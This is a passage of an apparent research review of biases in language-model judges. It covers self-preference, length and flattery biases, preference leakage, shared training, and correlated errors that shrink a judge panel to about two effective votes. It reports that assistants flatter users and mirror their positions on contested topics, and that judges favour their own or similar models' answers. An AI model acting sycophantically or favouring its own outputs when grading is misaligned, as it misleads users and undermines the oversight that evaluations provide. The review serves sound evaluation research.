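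The medical result is still compatible with the other part of the objection, that judges repeat their mistakes. If GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly rates a drug as the best treatment, it will recommend that drug in its answer and then rank the answer highly. Comparing judges counts that high ranking as self-preference, while Roytburg's baseline would subtract it wherever other models had given the same bad advice. Reference labels from physicians could show which judges were right, but the physicians have not finished their review.

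The preference also extends beyond the judge's own answers. The study included two models from each family, and judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than outsiders did. Ansari and colleagues don't separate the judge's own answer from its relative's, but the two published averages are enough to estimate both. Let o and s be the advantages, measured against judges from other families, that a judge gives to its own answer and to its relative's. The 1.22 compares each judge with seven others, one of which is the relative, so

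o − s/7 = 1.22 and (o + s)/2 = 1.27

which gives about 1.4 places for the judge's own answer and 1.2 for its relative's. A judge that had specifically recognised its own text should show a larger gap than this. The result fits better with a style, or a set of beliefs, that related models share.

### Models that penalise themselves

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that many models favour other models' answers over their own. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 requests, and treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points out of 10. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one from another model, with the pair shown in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often each model chose its own answer both times, and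 subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons between two other models' answers.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine penalised them and three showed almost no bias either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, choosing them both times in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 penalised its own most, choosing them both times in only 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%.

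As Yang and colleagues define it, the baseline can't remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although they say it does. In the baseline, either answer in a pair can be the one they count, so any preference for one is offset when they count the other. The baseline therefore comes to about half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, which measures the judge's consistency and not its preferences.

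Suppose a judge always prefers the longer answer, and its own answer is longer in 80% of the pairs. If its baseline is 50%, its measured self-preference is 30 points, even though it would rate an equally long answer from another model just as highly. A judge that prefers longer answers but writes short ones would appear to penalise itself. Claude's result may reflect something like this, or differences in quality that the two scoring models missed.

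Llama 3.2 3B's own rate and its baseline were both 0.7%, which means it almost never chose the same answer in both orders. It was therefore useless as a judge of these pairs, and its near-zero result isn't evidence of impartiality.

The study still shows that not all models prefer their own answers. Chae and colleagues also found large differences between individual judges. Some favoured their own answers and others disfavoured them, which left an average of almost zero. An average over many models is therefore a poor guide to any one of them.

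### Why one study finds a large effect and another almost none

*M-GATE*, a test of language skills (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), shows one of the smallest effects. In its translation task, a model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score from 1 to 5 how well the meaning survived. Burkert et al. compared each judge's score with the average of the other two judges' scores for the same translation. Judges favoured models from their own company by 0.025 points, and most of this came from the Google judge. When a judge scored translations by its own exact model, the effect was 0.035 points.

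Ranks exaggerate small differences when the answers are close in quality, which makes the contrast with the medical study look larger. A shift of 1.22 places is 17% of the seven places an answer can move, while 0.025 points is 0.6% of the range from 1 to 5. But in the medical study, the models with average ranks of 3.37 and 4.62 were only 0.25 points apart on the five-point scale.

Scores allow a fairer comparison with *M-GATE*. The eight judges in the medical study scored their own answers an average of 0.17 points higher than the other judges did, or 3.4% of the scale. This is about five times the effect in *M-GATE*, rather than nearly thirty times. Differences in strictness between judges cancel out of the average, because each judge counts equally as a scorer of its own answers and as a scorer of others' answers.

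The tasks probably explain much of the remaining gap. Burkert and colleagues' judges compared two short English texts, usually with a written statement of the meaning that had to be preserved, and were told to ignore style. The judges of medical answers had to decide for themselves what mattered most, and those answers could be long or short, cautious or direct. Even with the same eight judges, the effect was smaller on conversations with a simulated patient (0.53 to 0.62 places) than on written answers (1.22 places). It did not clearly change as the conversations grew from two to eight turns.

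How a study handles inconsistent verdicts also affects its estimate. In Awuni's study, swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, which the study counted as ties. Using only the pairs with the same winner in both orders raised the average own-family lift from 6.7 to 21.1 points. The higher figure isn't necessarily the true one, because it gives more weight to the more consistent judges and the easier pairs.

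| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ansari and colleagues | judges ranking the same medical answer | +1.22 places out of 7 |
| Awuni and colleagues | judge families choosing between the same answers | +6.7 percentage points |
| Roytburg and colleagues | votes for the judge's own and others' bad answers | about 10% of the earlier estimates remains |
| Yang and colleagues | own answer against one with a similar score | from −23 to +31 percentage points |
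| Chae and colleagues | scores for selections from a shared list | +0.003 points on a scale from 1 to 7 |
| Burkert and colleagues | judges scoring the same translation | +0.025 points on a scale from 1 to 5 |

### Does hiding the author help?

Ansari's judges weren't told who had written the answers, so most of their self-preference can't have come from names. When the researchers added the names for 200 of the questions, their self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places.

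Chae and colleagues did find an effect with a different label. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when told it was "your own selection" than when told it came from "another language model". The effect was the same whether or not the label was true. When they repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. These shifts are consistent with the small effect of labels in Khullar's experiment.

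The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the labels differ. The label "your own" tells the judge that it is the author. A model name does so only if the judge knows its own name, and it also lets the other models' reputations influence the judgement. Leaving out both kinds of label has no downside, but it removes only the bias that the labels cause.

Style is harder to hide. In Chen's experiment, having a third model rewrite every answer reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Rewriting can also introduce errors or remove details that the judge should assess. Yang and colleagues instead had the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then selected the answer that won on most of these criteria. This reduced the measured bias by 31.5% on average among the strongly biased models.

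A judge that approves an answer because it shares the writer's mistaken belief needs a correct reference answer or a way to check the facts. Blinding and rewriting will not help. A judge from another model family may not share the belief, and it also avoids the own-family preference that Awuni and Ansari measured.

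## How does training give different judges the same preferences?

Using another company's model as the judge avoids the problem of a model favouring its own family's answers, but the judge may still share many preferences with the model that wrote the answers. Companies train their chatbots in similar ways and on much of the same text, and they often add other models' answers to the training data.

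### From human choices to a trained judge

Most chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a preference model, also called a reward model, which scores responses. They then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. When later used as a judge, the chatbot may prefer the same features that raised its scores during training.

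The preference model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ turns their difference into a probability, as in Chen's formula for self-preference. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices people made. The data show only which response people preferred, so the preference model has to infer why.

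Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The best-fitting scores then put the longer answer ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Although that lead is small, a preference model that picks the higher score will choose the longer of two equally good answers every time. Other differences between answers weaken this effect in practice, but a slight human preference can still become a strong habit in the chatbot.

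### Confidence and agreement

Raters also mark down answers that express doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Human raters also clearly disliked hedging, though they showed no preference for expressions of certainty. A chatbot trained on such scores gets less reward for admitting doubt, even when the doubt is justified.

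*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) added arbitrary confidence scores to responses and found that reward models tended to prefer the responses with high scores. They chose many more of the worse responses when those had the high scores.

Agreement with the user is harder to study, because agreeing is often right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices published by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the features with the strongest effects, though no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses.

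*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question in three datasets of human choices between responses. It used a model to judge how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

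| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

They conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. The Chatbot Arena results fit this conclusion poorly, since the margin was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. A model was used to classify moral claims as invalid, although its overall verdicts matched the human reviewers' on about 92% of test items.

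The collections differ partly because different people did the rating. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, while Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. Two chatbots trained on Chatbot Arena votes could therefore both learn a tolerance for bad moral claims that neither would learn from Community Alignment.

Developers also use models as raters, so existing judges can pass their preferences on to the models they rate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a model trained with judges whose instructions played those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

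### Do preference models exaggerate what people like?

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to contain more of it and change little else. They also rewrote the original so that both versions had been through the same process. Three people and seven models then compared each pair. Four of the models were reward models trained on the same preference data, and three were general chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

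The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. On average, adding more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's. The paper describes the features as three times as predictive of the models' choices, but the difference in sign matters more. A preference model can turn a slight human preference into a firm rule, as in the 60% example, but that can't explain why a model would favor a feature that people dislike.

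The training data may explain these preferences. When only one of two responses contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon may often have come with expert content in those responses, and the reward models may have learned to value it even where it added nothing. When only one response was formatted as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. In the test, the reward models preferred lists about as strongly as people did, so they had learned a real human preference.

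When the answers differed in flattery, however, the general chatbots, which came from three companies, chose the more flattering one about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The four reward models chose it no more often than people did. The experiment can't show which part of the chatbots' training produced their shared preference.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether different data would change these preferences by adding training examples in which the answer with more of a feature, such as jargon, was marked as worse. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose slightly for lists and flattery, because the training pushed the models too far the other way. Their scores on RewardBench, a test of general judging ability, hardly changed, so that test would not have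 revealed these differences.

### Do judges still prefer longer answers?

Two large studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and found that ten chose the longer answer more often than people did. On average, the judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, and people 60.2%.

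The studies measured different things. Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict, without using human verdicts, and found that it was below 0.011 for every judge. A good judge should show a positive correlation if longer answers are usually better, and a judge biased towards length could show none if longer answers are usually worse. PRIMEAPE compares judges with people on the same pairs, so it measures whether judges favour length more than people do.

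That difference in method doesn't fully explain the results. If a judge chooses the longer answer 64.9% of the time and there are no ties, the correlation between being longer and winning is about 0.30. Using the exact difference in length would change this figure, but probably not enough to reduce it to 0.01. The answers in the two studies may differ, or Norman's calculation may have cancelled the effect. For example, Norman showed each pair in both orders, so if the calculation reversed the difference in length for the second order but not the verdict, the two halves would cancel out.

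In PRIMEAPE, judges favored longer answers more than people did mainly when the difference in length was large. For overall quality, judges chose the longer answer 9.1 percentage points more often than people when it was at least twice as long, but 0.2 points less often when the lengths differed by under a quarter. As Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge, longer answers also differ in content, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

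Researchers can isolate a preference for length better by changing the length themselves. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 paper with the same title as Thakur's study, did this in two ways: it padded answers without improving them, and it cut complete answers short. Three of the five judges preferred the padded answers, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude scored −0.12. All four chose the complete answer over the shortened one at least 88% of the time, so the three that preferred padding could still recognise completeness.

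*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless filler to answers and measured a length bias of 0.547 for a very small Qwen model and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. Length bias is therefore smaller in strong judges but still present, and Norman's near-zero figures are weak evidence that it has disappeared.

### Learning from the same text

Models can become alike before anyone trains them on preferences, because they learn from much of the same public text. In *M-GATE*, Burkert and colleagues found that the quality of models' translations into a language had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of that language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Judges from different companies are therefore likely to be weak in the same languages.

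The same study tested over 50 models on whether sentences were grammatical, and they erred more often by accepting ungrammatical sentences than by rejecting grammatical ones. Burkert and colleagues suggest that models accept errors that are common in their training text. The linguists deliberately chose test sentences that current models found hardest, so the test exaggerates how often models make such mistakes. But if several judges approve a sentence because its error was common in their training text, their agreement shows only that people often write that way.

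### Learning from other models

Developers also train models on text that other models have written. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours its "student", a model trained on the judge's own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 requests. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against each other.

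Their leakage score compares a student's win rate under its related judge, w, with its average under the two judges, m:

leakage = (w − m) / m

The researchers average this over the two students. If a student wins 61.8% of the time with its related judge and 38.2% with the other judge, its average is 50%. Its win rate with the related judge is 11.8 points above that average, so its leakage is 11.8/50, or 23.6%. That was the score for the Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The researchers then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

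| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| The same family, same series | 8.9% |
| The same family, different series | 2.8% |

The middle range covers two versions of the experiment, one that reused the same requests and one that used new ones. In both, the preference passed from the judge to one student, and then from that student to the next. A developer could therefore pick up a judge's style without ever using that judge's answers.

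The students of GPT-4o and Llama were an exception, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7%. This could mean that neither judge favoured its student. It could also mean that both judges already preferred the same style, which a comparison between them would not detect.

The judges did little better than guessing when asked to recognise their students' answers, and sometimes did worse. The students had recognisable styles, since a small text classifier identified which of three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting reduced it to 9.8%. Leakage was greater on subjective questions than on mathematics.

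Leakage also depended on how the student learned from the other model. It was 23.6% when the student imitated the model's answers and 5.2% when it learned from the model's choices between pairs of answers. Written answers seem to pass on a style more effectively than choices do, although the two kinds of training differ in other ways.

### Do different models give the same answers?

If models from different companies write alike, a judge that prefers familiar text would favour all of them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. A program converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that answers with similar meanings have a similarity score close to 1. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored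 0.81, and their descriptions of a phone case shared some phrases.

The lower end of Jiang's range is about what different ideas would produce. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that expressed clearly different ideas in response to the same request. Answers to unrelated requests typically score much lower, about 0.11, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary.

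Schaeffer and colleagues still found an effect after allowing for this. A similarity above 0.8 was two to three times as common among Jiang's answers as among answers with different ideas. However, the figure they took from Jiang is for repeated answers from a single model, so it is weak evidence about similarity between models.

Counting how often models choose the same metaphor gives better evidence of their similarity. When 15 recent models from three companies wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of their answers compared it to a river. So did 90.2% of answers from 43 of the models in Jiang's wider study. This may reflect human habit, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither paper has a usable sample of human answers to the same requests, so it is unclear how much of the similarity comes from the models' training methods and how much from ordinary human writing.

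### Why agreement can't reveal a shared bias

Suppose every judge's score for an answer is

score = quality + shared bias + individual error

This splits the bias from the first section's formula into a part shared by all the judges and a part specific to each judge, which counts here as individual error. Judge-specific differences arise even between judges with the same training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that scores varied widely among reward models set up identically.

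Suppose that quality has a variance of 1, shared bias 0.5 and each judge's own noise 0.5, and that these parts are uncorrelated. Each judge's scores then have a variance of 2. Two judges share the quality and bias parts, so their covariance is 1.5 and their correlation is 1.5/2 = 0.75. Each judge's correlation with quality is slightly lower, at 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Averaging n judges reduces the individual error to 0.5/n and leaves the shared bias as it was:

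correlation with quality = 1 / √(1.5 + 0.5/n)

With three judges this is 0.77, with ten it is 0.80, and with infinitely many it is only 0.82.

No amount of data on agreement would reveal this limit, because the judges' scores show only the combined variance of quality and shared bias. Any two variances that add up to 1.5 give the same correlation between judges.

| Variance of quality | Variance of shared bias | Correlation between two judges | Infinite panel's correlation with quality |
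|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | none |

In the last row, the judges agree as well as in the first, but they have learned nothing about quality.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) shows how easily a shared bias can escape notice. The paper simulates scores for how appropriately language learners phrase requests, with a bias toward long answers built into the model raters. Its standard checks of reliability and agreement did not detect the bias, which appeared only when the paper compared the models' scores with simulated human scores. Length correlated at 0.56 with the models' scores and 0.38 with the simulated human scores.

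We can measure the judges' shared bias by comparing them with a rater who doesn't have it. If a person's score is quality plus an independent error, its covariance with a judge's score is 1, while the covariance between two judges' scores is 1.5. The difference, 0.5, is the variance of the shared bias. PRIMEAPE found a similar pattern, with its five best judges agreeing more with each other (kappa 0.46) than with people (kappa 0.28). This doesn't prove that the judges share a bias, because less consistent human ratings would also lower agreement with people.

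Human raters can't expose every bias in this way, because some of the judges' biases came from people. If both people and models prefer long answers, the calculation counts that preference as quality. To reveal the bias, researchers need a test that changes only the length, or a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, such as whether a program runs.

### Moral, political and philosophical claims

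Many claims have no answer key, such as whether eating meat is wrong, whether people have free will or whether a country should abolish the death penalty. If ten models from different companies give the same verdict on one of these, they may agree because there are good reasons for it, or because they were trained on similar text and similar raters' judgments.

Agreement between models, like an earlier reviewer's verdict, supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is right than when it is wrong. If training would have produced the same verdict either way, the agreement adds no evidence, however many models agree.

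Some evidence suggests that language models have common leanings. In a 2024 study by David Rozado, 24 assistants leaned consistently towards left-libertarian answers on political questionnaires. Tao and colleagues found that the values expressed by five OpenAI models resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies.

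Questionnaires force a model to choose an answer, so Nogueira and colleagues used conversations instead. Simulated users talked with 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese about 38 topics, including abortion, the existence of God and economic policy. On each topic, one user agreed with a claim, one disagreed and one was undecided. Assistants mirrored the user's side at a median rate of 50% when users asked for the assistant's opinion, and 79% when users argued their side without asking. Many apparent opinions therefore did not hold up when users argued. A fresh evaluator that sees only the claim avoids this pressure, but the same model may not defend that verdict in a debate.

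Agreement with people is also harder to interpret on such questions. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests and found that model judges followed the average human rating less closely where people disagreed or where answers were of similar quality. Any judge's correlation with human ratings would tend to fall among answers that people rate similarly, because there is less difference to detect. On a contested question, the average rating may also be one that few raters gave.

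### Good reasons or common training?

A belief can be reliable even if everyone who holds it learned it from the same source. Models learned from shared text that the Earth is round, and their agreement reflects good evidence that people collected and wrote down. People get their moral views from families and cultures, and few would conclude that all moral views are therefore worthless. To discount the models' agreement, a critic has to show that the models would have given the same verdicts even if the reasons for them had been bad.

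Several tests could help to show this.

| What the researcher changes | If judges respond to reasons | If they follow a trained preference |
|---|---|---|
| A sound argument becomes a flawed one for the same conclusion | their rating of the argument falls | it stays high |
| Two political parties swap places in an otherwise identical case | the verdict stays the same | it changes with the party |
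| The user states the opposite opinion | the verdict stays the same | it may follow the user |
| The raters who supply the training choices come from another population | the verdict mostly stays the same | it follows the new raters |

The test with flawed arguments is the most direct, but someone has to establish the flaw independently of the judges. The flaw could be a contradiction or a false statistic, which people can check without settling the moral question. The party swap works only if nothing else relevant differs between the parties. A verdict that stays the same when the user's opinion changes could still come from a fixed bias.

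Changing the raters comes closest to testing the effect of training. A researcher could train copies of one model on choices from different populations, keep everything else the same, and compare the copies' verdicts. Bhattacharjee's results suggest that the choice of raters could matter, because Chatbot Arena voters and Community Alignment raters differed most on invalid moral claims. If the copies still agreed, preference training would be a less likely cause of their verdict. But the copies would all have learned from the same text before that training, so an assumption found in nearly all human writing could still explain their agreement.

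## Do different models make the same mistakes, and how much is a panel worth?

Models with similar training may also go wrong on the same questions, which matters when someone trusts the majority answer from several of them. The argument for trusting a majority goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each member of a jury is right more than half the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows.

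### What independence does for a majority

Take nine independent judges who are each right 68% of the time. Their majority is right whenever at least five of them are, and the probability of that is

P = Σ C(9, i) × 0.68ⁱ × 0.32⁹⁻ⁱ, for i from 5 to 9

which comes to 87.5%. Here C(9, i) is the number of ways to pick i judges out of nine. Three such judges would reach 75.8%, and 25 would reach 97%. The theorem also works in reverse. If each of the nine were right only 40% of the time, their majority would be right 27% of the time.

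Judges' errors are independent if, given the correct answer, one judge's mistake doesn't change the probability that the others are wrong. Nine identical copies of a judge all make the same mistakes, so their majority stays at 68%. Questions that are hard for every judge can also eliminate the benefit of a panel. Suppose 60% of the questions are easy, and each judge gets 90% of them right. The other 40% contain a trap, and each judge gets only 35% of those right. Each judge is then right on 68% of all questions. The majority of nine gets nearly all the easy questions right but only 17% of the trap questions, for a total of 67%, slightly worse than a single judge.

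### Measuring how far errors overlap

The usual measure is the correlation between two judges' errors. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates,

r = [P(both wrong) − p₁p₂] / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Two judges who are each wrong on 32% of items would both be wrong on 10.2% if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.39, they are both wrong on 18.7%.

When a question has more than two possible answers, this measure doesn't show whether two judges gave the same wrong answer or different ones. The difference matters because different answers alert the user to a mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

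Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined right and wrong answers in one measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This has the form of Cohen's kappa, but chance agreement comes from the models' accuracy. If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and each question has m options, it is

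a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions and give the same answer 80% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52, so their similarity is (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.58. The full version of the measure uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

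Both papers' baselines assume that models are equally likely to pick any wrong option. But in the Arabic version of *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning about proverbs, wrong options that closely resembled the right one drew 34.4% of the models' errors, while options from randomly chosen groups drew 26.9%. Some of the agreement above the baseline therefore comes from some wrong options being more tempting than others.

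### How often do models choose the same wrong answer?

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. In HELM, a public collection of results from 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. In another public collection, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict.

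Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but on HELM accuracy mattered more. By the paper's estimates, when two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. Being from the same company adds only about two percentage points. Models from different companies can also share mistakes. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

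### Shared mistakes raise a model's score

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model's answers serve as the answer key for the others. The judge then gives credit for any mistake it shares and takes credit away for any question it got wrong and the other model got right. The error in a model's score is therefore

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both give the same wrong answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

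Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly and marks a model's answer correct only when it matches the judge's own. A weaker model answers 60% of questions correctly, but loses 5 points because the judge is wrong on 5% of all questions where the model is right. Both are wrong on another 15%, and if they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the model gains 9 points, for a score of 64%. A stronger model answers 90% correctly, but loses 14 points on questions that the judge gets wrong. Both are wrong on only 6% of questions, so at the same rate of matching errors it gains 3.6 points, for a score of just under 80%. The two scores differ by about 16 points, although the models' true accuracies differ by 30.

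In the HELM results, judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. But these judges only compared answers. A judge that reads a better model's explanation may recognise that its own answer was wrong.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges decide, without a reference, whether 39 models' written answers to difficult questions were right. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to the judge. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate (51% against 41%).

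All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and score was 0.35 to 0.45 for the four largest judges and 0.60 to 0.65 for the others. Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who favour candidates like themselves. But as with self-preference, shared false beliefs would produce the same correlation.

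### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured each model's similarity to models from other developers in its group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

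Faulty answer keys might partly explain why strong models make the same mistakes. A weak model makes many kinds of mistake, but a strong model's few remaining "mistakes" will include the questions where the key is wrong, and every strong model will fail those in the same way. Krumdick found that 15 of 40 reference answers in MT-Bench were wrong or badly reasoned, so this can be a serious problem.

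These models all date from early 2025 or before, and later evidence on the trend is indirect. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) includes an exploratory comparison of three GPT models with three Claude models on graduate-level science questions. At the two smaller sizes, the GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would produce. This result did not extend to the largest size, which is the opposite of what the trend would predict. In Ding's main study, GPT-4.1 answered each science question 50 times. It gave the same answer in at least 80% of attempts on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

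### Nine judges and two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much overlapping errors weaken a panel of judges. The nine judges were language models from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

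The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of votes, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information. If each judge's error has variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the average of k judges has error variance

σ² × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

An average of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

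effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges provide 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Five of the judges would provide about 1.96, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would provide only 1/0.391, or 2.56.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge, Qwen3 32B, was right on 71.8%. Kohli repeated the test with two similar collections and with RewardBench, where the judges chose the better of two answers.

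| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

Rewording the instructions or raising the temperature barely changed the number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94.

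Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would be if the judges made mistakes independently. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI pairs and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). Independent judges would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right on only 63.1% of pairs.

### The simulated independent panel

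The fourth column of the table comes from a simulation. Kohli divided the pairs into three groups by how much people had disagreed about them, then measured how often each judge gave each label for each correct label in each group. The simulation drew each judge's vote at random and independently from those frequencies, then took the label with the most votes. Its 94.0% on MNLI is higher than the 87.5% in the opening example mainly because MNLI has three labels. Wrong votes can split between two labels, so the correct one can win with only four votes.

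The real panel fell 22 points short of this, and Kohli attributes little of the shortfall to difficulty. But the simulation can account only for difficulty that shows up as disagreement among people, so if a sentence pair misleads language models without dividing people, the simulation treats the resulting errors as independent. In the example with trap questions, a simulation that didn't account for which questions were traps would predict 87.5%, and one that did would predict the true 67%. The shortfall therefore shows that the judges fail on the same items, but not whether the judges or the items are the cause.

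Some of the items are ambiguous. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI pairs, and for 22 of these, fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" label. Kohli compared the models with simulated panels of people, drawing ten labels at random for each pair from the hundred that people had given. Because the draws were independent, any correlation between the simulated people comes from the items. These panels provided 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, so ambiguity alone can reduce a panel's effective votes by about half. The models lost more than this, though the comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a random draw adds independent noise that judges running at temperature 0 don't have.

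Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the votes of 32 judges with the full spread of human labels, rather than treating the most common label as the truth. They asked how many randomly chosen people would match that spread as well as the panel did. The panel was equivalent to 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI, and adding more judges of the same kind would barely raise these numbers. Counting errors against a single correct label gave about two effective votes, as in Kohli's study.

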